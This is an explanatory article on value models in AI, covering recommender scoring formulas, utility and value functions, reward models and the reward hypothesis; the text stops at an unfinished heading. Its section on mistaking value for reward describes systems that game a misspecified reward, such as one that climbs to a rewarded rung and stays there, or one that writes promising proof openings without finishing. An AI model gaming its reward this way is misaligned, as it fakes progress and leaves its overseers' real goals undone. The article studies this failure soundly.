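# Value models in AI: how many-sided outcomes are scored with a single number, and how the scores are used

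## What is a value model?

A value model is a function that takes a description of an outcome along several dimensions and returns one number for how good that outcome is. The outcome might be the result of showing someone a certain post, sending a chatbot's answer, or giving a donated kidney to one patient rather than another. If x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the n things measured or predicted about the outcome, the value model v returns the number v(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). A computer can use these scores to sort options, pick the top one, or learn to produce outcomes that score higher.

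In artificial intelligence, engineers usually use machine learning to fit some or all of the function to records of what people did or preferred, instead of writing every part by hand. Social media feeds are the most familiar example. Decision analysts, who help companies and governments make complicated choices, were writing value models decades before these feeds existed, using numbers from interviews rather than from data.

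### From options to a choice

A value model handles one step of a decision process. First, a person or program lists the options. A model or an expert then predicts the outcome of each option, and the value model scores the predicted outcomes. The last step is to choose the option with the highest score or show all the options in order of score.

*Practical Value Models* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 2012) distinguishes a consequence model from a value model. A consequence model contains the facts and uncertainties and predicts what may happen. A value model contains the tradeoffs and risk tolerance people use to judge those possible outcomes. The distinction is useful when a system chooses badly, because more data about the world can fix a wrong forecast but not wrong scoring.

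Recommender systems select which posts, videos or songs a person sees each time they open an app. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the one behind Explore, the part of Instagram where people go to discover something new. The software gathers thousands of candidates from a pool of billions, and a small model that needs little computing power cuts them down to about a hundred. A larger neural network predicts, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to click on it, like it or ask to see less of its kind. A value model turns those predictions into a score for the post. A final step can then apply rules that the score leaves out, such as not showing posts from the same author in a row.

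Some scoring of this sort is hard to avoid. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that a news recommender that bans false stories must still choose among the rest. To rank those, its designers need a definition of good as well as bad.

### Instagram's formula

Meta has published the general form of the Explore formula, and itself calls it a "value model":

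expected value = P(click) × W(click) + P(like) × W(like) − P(see less) × W(see less) + …

Each P is a predicted probability between 0 and 1, and each W is a weight that sets how much that probability counts. The minus sign means that a higher probability of "see less" lowers the score, and the dots stand for further terms of the same kind. Meta doesn't publish the actual weights, so this example uses invented ones: 1 for a click, 2 for a like and, at first, 20 for "see less".

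| | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score if "see less" weighs 20 | Score if "see less" weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.32 | 0.356 |

Post A draws more clicks than post B, but also more "see less" responses. A's score is 0.30 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. B's is 0.20 + 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.32, so B ranks first. Cutting the weight on "see less" from 20 to 2 puts A first, with 0.38 to B's 0.356. The two scores are equal at a weight of 5, and A ranks first at any weight below that.

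Neither the posts nor the user changed between the two calculations, and all six predictions stayed the same. What changed was the judgment of how much annoyance a click is worth. With a weight of 20, one extra percentage point of "see less" cancels twenty points of clicking; with a weight of 2 it cancels only two. Better machine learning could make the six probabilities more accurate and would still leave open which of these exchange rates is right. (Only the ratios between the weights affect the order. Doubling all three doubles both scores and leaves the same post on top.)

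### The basic terms

An *attribute* is one measured or predicted dimension of an outcome. In the Explore formula, the attributes are the three probabilities. Choosing attributes involves a judgment about what matters, even before anyone sets their weights. Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of an agency that wants to minimize loss of life. The agency takes a position on a hard moral question when it chooses what to count. If it counts deaths, a ten-year-old's death and an eighty-year-old's count the same. If it counts expected years of life lost, which are 66 for the child and 6 for the older person, saving the child counts eleven times as much.

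A *weight* is the factor that sets how much an attribute counts in the total, and it makes sense only together with the attribute's unit. Keeney objects to statements such as "casualties are five times as important as costs", because they leave out how many casualties and how much money. A usable statement would be "avoiding one casualty is as desirable as saving five million dollars". Feed weights similarly depend on circumstances. If a platform makes its like button bigger, people press it more readily, and each like becomes weaker evidence that they valued the post. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives this as one reason why platforms keep adjusting their weights.

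The *aggregation rule*, also known as scalarization, is the formula that turns the several attribute scores into one number. A weighted sum is the most common rule, and it allows compensation: a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. Other rules treat the same attributes differently. For Suggested Posts, the recommendations at the end of a user's Instagram feed, Meta's *Designing a constrained exploration system* (2020) gives a product instead of a sum:

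value = P(like)^W(like) × (1 − P(not interested))^W(see less)

The weights are now exponents. A post with no chance of a like scores zero, however inoffensive it is, whereas in the Explore formula a high chance of a click could still lift it. The logarithm of the score is a weighted sum of logarithms, so a rise in the chance of a like from 1% to 2% helps a post as much as a rise from 10% to 20%. In a plain weighted sum, the second rise would add ten times as much to the score as the first. Real systems can mix sums and products. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the value model of Instagram's main feed as a weighted sum that also multiplies some groups of terms.

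A *policy* is the rule or model a system uses to choose its actions. "Show the posts in order of score" and "show the posts in order of score, but never two in a row by the same author" are both policies. They can use the same value model, but they produce different feeds.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want, usually because nobody can measure the real thing directly or often enough. Meta describes its Explore score as an "approximation of the value that each media brings to a user", and bases that approximation on clicks and likes. Clicks alone turned out to be a poor proxy. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) recount in *What are you optimizing for?* that early recommender systems often ranked items by the chance of a click, which pushed up items with attention-grabbing titles whatever their quality. Engineers then added proxies that are harder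 to game and better reflect interest, such as how long a reader stays on a page before coming back.

### Three degrees of learning

Value models differ in how much of them is learned from data. In the simplest ones, machine learning supplies the predictions and people set the weights. Instagram's main feed still works roughly like this. Large learned models predict each kind of engagement, but the value model that adds up the predictions is, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "a formula, not a learned function". Engineers can therefore add a term by changing a configuration file, and can ship or revert the change within hours. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a ranking model predicts the chance of each action, such as a comment or a long look at a post, and an objective function combines the predictions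 using weights. *ReAlign* (2026), a method for reordering lists of recommendations, uses weights that are "manually specified" to reflect the business importance of each objective.

At Instagram, people set the weights only indirectly. They choose a few company-wide metrics, and an automated search tries out weights on live traffic and keeps those that do best on these metrics.

A system can also learn to vary its weights with the situation. Pinterest, where users save images called Pins, ranks its home feed by a weighted sum much like Instagram's. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, added a network that selects weights for every request, using the user's profile, recent actions, device and time of day. It sets the weights for only the two predictions that contribute most to the score, which are saves and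 how many Pins the user will go on to see alongside related Pins. Each weight can take seven values, which gives 49 combinations. To learn which combination suits which request, the engineers first assigned combinations at random to some of the traffic and recorded what users did. In live tests, the personalized weights raised the number of successful sessions, a core engagement measure at Pinterest, by 0.13%.

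That is a small gain by everyday standards, and the design is more interesting than the number. For each combination of weights the network predicts two results, saves and related-Pin views, and something has to trade these off. The trade-off is a dial between 0 and 1, which Zhou and colleagues call α:

α × (predicted related-Pin views) + (1 − α) × (predicted saves)

Managers choose α after looking at a chart of the achievable trade-offs. The learned weights therefore depend on another weighted sum, a small value model whose weights people still set by judgment.

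Designers can also use data to decide how much each behavior should count as evidence of value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) reports a test of this approach on millions of Twitter users. The researchers assumed that anyone who clicks "See less often" on a tweet does not value it, and used that response as an anchor for estimating value from other behaviors. In the resulting model, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. Nobody had to rank the three by hand, but the ranking depends on whether the assumption about "See less often" holds.

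Finally, a network can replace the formula and learn the whole mapping from predictions to score. He, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this at Kuaishou, a short-video platform with hundreds of millions of daily users, and describe it in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*. They acknowledge that handmade formulas need little computation and are flexible and easy to interpret, but argue that the formulas fit individual users badly. New users at Kuaishou express satisfaction by following accounts at more than twice the rate of the most active users, so a single weight on follows cannot suit both groups.

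The Kuaishou network takes in all the candidate videos for a request at once, along with the existing predictions about each, and scores every video. A video's score can therefore depend on the other candidates. Choosing what to train the network on was harder, because no single signal records whether a viewer was satisfied. The engineers used an ordering of reactions. A video that drew several kinds of positive reaction from a user ranks above one that drew a single kind, which ranks above one that drew none, and training pushes the higher-ranked video's score above the lower-ranked one's. Training also rewards agreement with the order that each separate prediction would give.

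After Kuaishou deployed the system, total time spent in the app rose by 1.39%. Time in the app is a proxy, so the increase does not show whether viewers were better off. Because the system replaced the formula, outsiders can no longer question the weights on likes or follows. The engineers still made a value judgment when they decided that a like plus a share is better than a like alone, but finding it requires some knowledge of the training procedure.

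### Who uses the term

Decision analysts use "value model" for a function they build with the people making a decision. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes the usual form, which scores an option on each attribute and then combines the scores, typically by adding them. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, cite a large model from 1998 that used 134 attributes to evaluate 43 concepts for future US Air Force systems. The analysts had project teams agree on the shape of the curve that converted each raw measurement into a score, such as a straight line or an S. The analysts then weighted the scores and added them.

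The name "value model" is common among feed engineers but not universal. Thorburn and colleagues note that some platforms call the same formula a "scoring function", and Pinterest's engineers call it a "utility".

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward, often use the term differently, for a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, for example from a half-finished answer. Work on training language models, such as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) and *Le Critique* (2026), uses "value model" in this sense. The network is also commonly called a critic.

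## How does a value model differ from a utility function, a reward model and a value function?

Economists, decision analysts and engineers use several functions that turn a situation into one number, and they call more than one of them "value". An example shows how they differ. A language model is halfway through an algebra proof. Every line so far is correct and easy to follow, but the obvious next step is to divide both sides of an equation by a quantity that might be zero, which would invalidate the argument.

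A value model scores the half page on its attributes. Suppose the page gets 0.9 for clarity, 1 for the share of correct lines and 0.5 for completeness, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The weighted total is 0.87 out of 1, which is high for a proof that will probably fail. A designer could add the chance of success as a fourth attribute, but would then need a way to predict it.

### Utility functions

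A utility function is a numerical record of what an agent prefers. The preferences come first and the numbers describe them. The standard version goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 proved a theorem about choices between gambles. A gamble here is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing counts as a gamble with one outcome. The theorem needs four axioms, which must hold for all gambles A, B and C:

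- *Completeness*: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
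- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected u. A gamble's expected u is the average of u over its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof also shows how to find u. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. For example, a mathematician might rank a correct proof as best, a published error as worst, and no proof in between. If she is indifferent between no proof and a gamble with a 70% chance of a correct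 proof and a 30% chance of a published error, then no proof has a utility of 0.7. If she plans to publish whatever the language model produces, and the half page has a 10% chance of leading to a correct proof, its expected utility is 0.1. That is less than the 0.7 for having no proof, so she should throw the half page away.

The numbers are fixed except for their scale and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. Calling one outcome "twice as good" as another on this scale is therefore meaningless, and so is adding two people's utilities without an assumption that makes them comparable.

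A utility function represents an agent's preferences, but a value model doesn't have to. Instagram's Explore formula ranks posts whether or not anyone has preferences that match its weights. The formula has the form of an expected utility, since it multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds the results. The Suggested Posts formula instead raises probabilities to powers and multiplies them, so it doesn't have that form.

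Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the theorem justifies, in theory, representing preferences with a single function. But the theorem applies to one agent whose preferences already obey the axioms. The people whose judgments train chatbots change their minds over time, react to how the options appear on a screen, and disagree with one another, so the theorem does not guarantee that one utility function fits all of their answers.

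### Sure outcomes and gambles

Decision analysts often keep two functions apart: a value function v for outcomes that are certain, and a utility function u for gambles. (This "value function" has nothing to do with the one in reinforcement learning, described below.)

In its weakest form, v only puts outcomes in order, and any formula that preserves the order would work as well. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) developed the theory of a stronger form, in which differences between scores also measure how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. Smith and Dyer illustrate it with a new doctor weighing job offers in five cities. She gives San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. The scores give her ranking, and their differences show that moving from Boston to San Francisco would be a bigger improvement for her than moving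 from Ann Arbor to Chicago.

Suppose she must choose between a sure job in Los Angeles and a coin flip between San Francisco and Ann Arbor. The flip has the higher average v, 50 points against 40 for Los Angeles. Yet she may hate leaving her future to a coin and take Los Angeles. Describing her choices between gambles then requires a different function, such as u = 10√v, which gives Los Angeles 63 and the flip 50. Both functions rank the five cities in the same order, so their rankings can differ only when a choice involves chance.

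*Relative Risk Aversion* (Dyer and Sarin, 1981) uses the two functions to separate two reasons for turning down a gamble. Imagine someone who is indifferent between three oranges for sure and an even chance of eight oranges or none. Economists would normally call this person risk averse, because the gamble pays four oranges on average. But if going from zero oranges to three matters to the person as much as going from three to eight, the gamble and the three oranges have the same average value. The person's indifference then reflects a declining appetite for oranges, not a dislike of risk.

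Some economists have never accepted v, because judgments about how *strongly* someone prefers one thing to another don't correspond to any choice that an observer could check. Mark Machina wrote that, if asked to compare two improvements in this way, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". Others accept such judgments but doubt that they need a separate function. Experimental results are also mixed. *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* reports behavioral differences between u and v, while Abdellaoui et al. (2007) found that choice-based utilities, once the measurements were made consistent, agreed with utilities derived without choices. They concluded that a single concept of utility might be enough.

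The dispute matters to anyone who builds a value model, because scores that come from comparing outcomes that are certain may rank those outcomes perfectly and still lead a system to bad choices when it averages the scores over uncertain outcomes. Anyone who averages the scores is taking a position on risk, perhaps without noticing.

### Reward functions and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system acts step by step and receives numbers, called rewards, along the way. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a complete reward function for chess: 1 for a winning position at the end, −1 for a losing one, and 0 for every other position. A player who is a queen ahead in the middle of the game still gets 0. Similarly, a reward function for proofs might give 1 for a finished proof that passes a checker and 0 for everything else,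 including the half page written so far.

Nobody can write such a rule for a good poem or a helpful answer, so engineers learn one from data. A *reward model* is a learned model that scores answers or actions, and its scores are used for training or selection. According to Lambert, the usual kind is a language model that reads a prompt and a finished answer, with a small extra layer that outputs one score. Engineers typically fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 5 to every score would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

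Of the functions in this section, a reward model is the closest to a value model, because it also condenses something many-sided into one number for how good it is. But a reward model usually has no explicit list of attributes with set weights, such as 30% for clarity. Its score may depend on any feature of the text that helped to predict people's choices.

A reward model trained on finished answers is also a poor guide to half a proof. A *process reward model* scores each step of the reasoning instead, and would give half a proof full marks if every step were correct. As Lambert points out, the labels used to train such a model record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the argument is on the right path. An *outcome reward model* should do better here, because it predicts after each word or piece of a word whether the final answer will be correct.

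### Value functions

The value function of reinforcement learning gives the total reward to expect from a state onward if the system follows a given policy. For a state s and a policy π,

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 1 and a reward of 1 for a correct finished proof, the value of the half page is the probability that this policy will complete it correctly.

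Suppose that nine times out of ten, the language model divides by the risky quantity without checking whether it is zero, and the proof fails. If it succeeds in the remaining cases, the half page has a value of 0.1. A more careful model, which treats the zero case separately and finishes correctly eight times out of ten, gives the same half page a value of 0.8. The reward function is the same in both cases, and the value model still scores the page 0.87 because the text is as clear and complete as before.

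This dependence on the policy is the clearest difference between a value function and the other functions. If training removes the language model's careless habit, a critic trained on the old attempts will underestimate the value of pages like this one, so engineers must retrain it on new attempts.

An outcome reward model resembles a critic and can have the same architecture. Lambert distinguishes them by their training, since the outcome model learns from a fixed set of labeled answers, while a critic learns from what the current policy does. The outcome model's prediction for a half-finished proof therefore reflects how similar proofs in its training set turned out, which depends on how good their writers were at finishing them.

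Not everyone distinguishes between these terms. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on AI alignment, uses "learned value function", "learned reward model" and "learned critic" as names for one thing. This is somewhat reasonable for a system that chooses among plans by their critic scores, because the critic then does the job of a value model. But an option can still have a high reward and a low learned value. The essay's example is an addictive drug, which would be rewarding to take but which many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted.

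### Mistaking value for reward

Suppose an agent climbs a ladder only to reach a key. In reinforcement learning, the top of the ladder has a high value but no reward. Designers who also reward the climb are treating a means as an end, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this can cause severe misalignment.

The example has three states. The reward is 0 in the waiting state, −1 in the middle state and large, say 20, in the goal state. The system can try to move from waiting to the middle state, and from there it can go on to the goal before it returns to waiting. If each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds one time in a hundred, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. The best possible policy is to keep trying to leave the waiting state and then go on to the goal.

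Now suppose the designer gives the middle state a reward of 1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. A full round then earns 21, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state forever earns 1 per step. A system that maximizes this mistaken reward will therefore stay in the middle state and never reach the goal again. Its true reward will be −1 at every step, the worst result available.

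Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as a reward function that, apart from scale and zero point, equals

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value under the best policy

for some β above 0 and at most 1. They prove that however small β is, the example produces the worst possible behavior once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this example. They expect similar trouble wherever a system can rarely revisit the states with high rewards but can linger in states that are promising and unrewarding.

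Learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem, because people choose with the future in mind. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them but want to stay healthy. The common method for learning rewards from comparisons assumes that people judge a stretch of behavior only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues analyzed what happens if people also count the rewards they expect after it ends. If people compare single steps and the data is unlimited, the method's output is called a reward but is actually the value function plus a constant. Comparing longer stretches yields a mixture of reward and value.

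In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder on the way to a key. A system trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. If annotators compare pages of unfinished proofs and favor the ones that seem close to a solution, a system rewarded for every such page could likewise learn to keep writing promising openings instead of finishing the proof.

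Rewarding progress can help a system that would otherwise learn slowly because it gets feedback only at the end. But Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned in their 1998 textbook that a system rewarded for subgoals might reach them "without achieving the real goal". A year later, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a safer way to give such bonuses. Their method adds reward when the situation becomes more promising and subtracts it when the situation becomes less promising, so the system can't build up reward by going back and forth. These bonuses speed up learning without changing which policies are best.

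### The reward hypothesis

Most of reinforcement learning relies on what Sutton named the *reward hypothesis*, the assumption that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. If it is true, every goal has a reward function that captures it, even if no one can find that function.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out exactly when the hypothesis holds. It describes a goal as a set of preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories. If these preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the utility that step adds. The hypothesis is then almost trivially true, but the reward may depend on the whole history. Practical methods are designed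 for a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest observation and action.

For that, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom. Take any step t and any two futures A and B. Putting t in front of both futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can therefore shrink the difference in value between two futures, even to zero, but it can never reverse which one is better. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward and a discount factor of this kind represent them.

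Ordinary goals can break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot should lay a table with the fork on one side of the plate and the knife on the other, in either arrangement. The knife's correct side depends on where the fork went, so a reward that depends only on where the knife is placed can't express the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markov reward can express some tasks, and gives efficient algorithms that detect such tasks and construct a reward for the others. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the description of the situation. In this example, an ordinary reward works once the robot's latest observation includes the fork's position.

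Goals with a budget cause a deeper problem. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its *average* energy use within a limit. Plan A earns $10 and exactly meets the limit. Plan B earns $30 but goes one unit over, so the owner prefers A. Plan C earns nothing and stays one unit under. A coin flip between B and C meets the limit on average and earns an average of $15, while a flip between A and C earns an average of only $5, so the owner now prefers the flip with B. This reversal violates independence, and describing the situation in more detail doesn't fix it.

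This could mean that the hypothesis is false, or that the owner's goal is badly formed and should penalize energy use instead of limiting it. The theorem doesn't establish which is right, and Bowling and colleagues say that they offer neither a simple confirmation nor a refutation. Preferences that leave some options unranked also fail, because they violate completeness. Even when all five axioms hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, not that any particular value model or reward model outputs it.

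### The functions compared

| Function | Input | What the number means | Depends on a policy? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | An outcome described by several attributes | How good the outcome is, given the chosen weights and formula | No, though predicted attributes may | People's judgments, data or both |
| Utility function | An outcome; gambles get the average | An agent's preferences, including its attitude to risk | No | The agent's choices between gambles |
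| Value function in decision analysis | An outcome that is certain | Rank, and in the stronger form strength of preference | No | Interviews and direct judgments |
| Reward function | A state, a step or a finished result | What the system earns at that point | No | A designer's rule, or learning from people |
| Reward model | Usually a prompt and an answer | A learned estimate of quality or correctness | Not by definition, though predictions about unfinished answers reflect who wrote the training data | Comparisons or labels |
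| Value function in reinforcement learning | A state, such as a half-finished proof | Expected total reward from there on | Yes | Calculation, or learning from the policy's own attempts |

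## When can several dimensions of an outcome be reduced to one number?

The first two von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of outcomes. Some philosophers doubt that people have such a ranking of everything they care about. If someone does have one, a value model still needs a function that gives better outcomes higher numbers, and a formula for it that is simple enough to use.

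### Rankings without a number

For a finite list of outcomes, the function always exists. The worst outcome gets 0, the next one up gets 1, and so on. The function also exists for an endless list, as Dean explains in *Utility Maximization 2*. We can number the outcomes one at a time, giving each new one a number between those of its neighbors in the ranking, because there is always another number between any two.

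When attributes vary continuously, it may be impossible to reduce them to one number. A *lexicographic ordering* compares outcomes on the most important attribute and uses the next one only to break ties, the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. For example, a car buyer might always want the safer car and care about comfort only when two cars are equally safe. Here, safety can be any real number, and comfort is either low or high.

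Dean proves that no function can represent this ranking. Suppose there were such a function u. At each level of safety, u gives the comfortable car a higher number than the uncomfortable one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety can't overlap, because even an uncomfortable car ranks above every car that is less safe. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so each level of safety has a fraction of its own. But there are as many levels of safety as real numbers, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

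In the 1950s the economist Gerard Debreu proved that if a ranking of outcomes described by n real numbers is complete, transitive and continuous, then some continuous function represents it. A ranking is continuous if, whenever A is better than B, every outcome close enough to A is also better than every outcome close enough to B. (The continuity axiom for gambles is a different condition.) The car buyer's ranking isn't continuous, because the buyer prefers the more comfortable of two equally safe cars, but the slightest improvement in the other car's safety reverses that preference.

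Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a ranking of outcomes to be represented by a single score. Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) gives the exact condition, which requires a countable set of outcomes that is dense in the ranking, much as the fractions are dense among the real numbers. Fishburn concedes that this condition has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

Lexicographic preferences can also be represented by several numbers instead of one. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, gives each outcome a list of numbers and compares the lists in dictionary order.

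Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice every attribute has finitely many levels and even a lexicographic ordering can be written as a weighted sum. If safety comes first and runs from 0 to 10 in whole steps, and comfort runs from 0 to 100, the score 101 × safety + comfort preserves the ordering, because one step of safety adds more to the score than the full range of comfort. But this requires an extreme weight. If the computer records safety to three decimals, the weight must exceed 100,000, and an error of 0.001 in the safety prediction can then override any difference in comfort.

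### When a weighted sum works

Knowing that a function exists doesn't help much if someone has to fill it in outcome by outcome. Ten attributes with ten levels each give 10 billion possible outcomes. A sum needs only 100 numbers, one for each level of each attribute. The usual form is

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here vᵢ converts the level of attribute i into a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The weights λᵢ are positive and add up to 1.

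Some sensible rankings can't be expressed as a sum of separate scores. Fishburn's example is a choice of dinners for two nights. Someone who likes variety prefers steak tonight if tomorrow's dinner is chicken, and chicken tonight if tomorrow's is steak. In a sum, tomorrow's dinner can't change whether steak or chicken scores higher tonight.

A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the ranking of outcomes that differ only within the group stays the same at every level of the other attributes. If this holds for every possible group, the attributes are *mutually preferentially independent*. Scoring outcomes by adding up a value for each attribute requires mutual preferential independence, because attributes that are the same in two outcomes add the same amount to both totals and so don't affect which total is higher.

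A car buyer's preferences can violate the condition in a less obvious way. Suppose a buyer would pay €1,000 extra for better seats in a car with good brakes. If the brakes might not work, the buyer would leave the car in the garage and pay nothing for better seats. The buyer may never prefer less comfort or a higher price, but how much they would pay for comfort still depends on the brakes. If a score that adds separate terms for comfort, price and brakes favors paying the extra €1,000 when the brakes are good, it also favors paying it when they might not work.

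With three or more attributes, Smith and Dyer note, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. (The theorem also assumes technical conditions such as continuity.) Two attributes need a further condition, as another of Fishburn's examples shows. It ranks nine outcomes by these numbers:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 3 | Y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
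| X = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| X = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More X is always better and so is more Y, so neither attribute's ranking depends on the other. Now suppose that a sum f(X) + g(Y) gives the same ranking. The table has a tie at 4 and another at 6, so

f(2) + g(1) = f(1) + g(3)
f(1) + g(5) = f(3) + g(1)

Adding the two lines and canceling leaves f(2) + g(5) = f(3) + g(3). The outcomes (2, 5) and (3, 3) should therefore tie, but the table gives them 42 and 36. For attributes that vary continuously, it is enough to rule out mismatches of this kind. This result goes back to Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960).

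Dimensions that seem to interact in a formula can still be independent, because independence depends only on how the formula ranks outcomes. Smith and Dyer describe a person who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for yearly consumption. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing the ranking, so an additive value function exists. That function has to add the logarithms of the three terms, since no weighted sum of the terms themselves gives the same ranking.

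An analyst can easily use the wrong scale when adding up the dimensions. A person asked for the halfway point between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1 would naturally answer 0.6, but on the scale required for the sum, it is about 0.45.

When independence fails, the usual fix is to regroup the attributes. The buyer can score brakes and comfort together as one attribute, ride quality, and then weigh that against the price. Feed formulas that multiply some terms before adding the rest have a similar structure.

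Fishburn warns that "additive utilities might not exist in some situations where their use seems attractive". He suggests deliberately searching for outcomes that violate the condition. If nobody can find any, an additive utility becomes more credible.

### The multiplicative formula

Gambles demand more of a formula, because the size of the scores now matters as well as their order. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, a 1971 paper by Keeney, introduced the condition that analysts use here. An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if preferences between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels of the others. If this holds for every group of attributes, the utility function takes one of two forms. One is the sum. The other is the multiplicative formula that Keeney developed with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, and their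 book, which Raiffa and Keeney (1975) circulated as *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, became the standard text on the subject:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each uᵢ runs from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best, and u does the same for the whole outcome. The constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome that is best on attribute i and worst on everything else. K is the interaction constant. With two attributes, the formula becomes

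u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + Kk₁k₂u₁u₂

A sum leaves out the last term. K needs no separate estimate, because an outcome that is best on every dimension must have a utility of 1, which determines K once the kᵢ are known.

Suppose a car is scored only on its brakes and comfort, from 0 when both are at their worst to 1 when both are at their best. The best brakes with the worst comfort score 0.3, and the best comfort with the worst brakes scores 0.1. These add up to 0.4, so the interaction term, K × 0.3 × 0.1, must supply the other 0.6, which makes K = 20. Going from the worst comfort to the best then adds 0.1 with the worst brakes but 0.7 with the best. A positive K therefore means that the attributes are complements, so improving one adds more utility when the other is good.

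A negative K means that the attributes are substitutes. If they are the quality of a main brake and of a backup brake, either alone might provide most of the safety, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The interaction term is then −0.5, because a second good brake adds less once the first one works. If the kᵢ add up to 1, K is zero and the formula is a plain sum.

A choice between two coin flips can reveal the sign of K. In the first flip, heads gives the best level of both attributes and tails gives the worst of both. In the second, heads gives the best level of the first attribute and the worst of the second, and tails gives the reverse. In either flip, each attribute has an even chance of being at its best, so someone with an additive utility function is indifferent between them. The buyer of brakes and comfort prefers the first flip, which has an expected utility of 0.5 against 0.2 for the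 second. For the main and backup brakes, the second flip is better, with an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.5.

Checking utility independence for every group of attributes would be tedious. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) requires only as many assumptions as there are attributes, and each involves only a tradeoff between two attributes or gambles on one. The paper applies the method to a six-attribute problem concerning Mexico City's airport.

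The multiplicative formula also can't represent a buyer who stops caring about seats when the brakes are bad. Taking the logarithm turns its product into a sum, so it too satisfies preferential independence, and the tradeoff between comfort and price still can't depend on the brakes. When outcomes are certain, a sum of suitably curved scores gives the same ranking as the multiplicative formula whatever K is, so K matters only when there is risk.

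### How much a gain can make up for a loss

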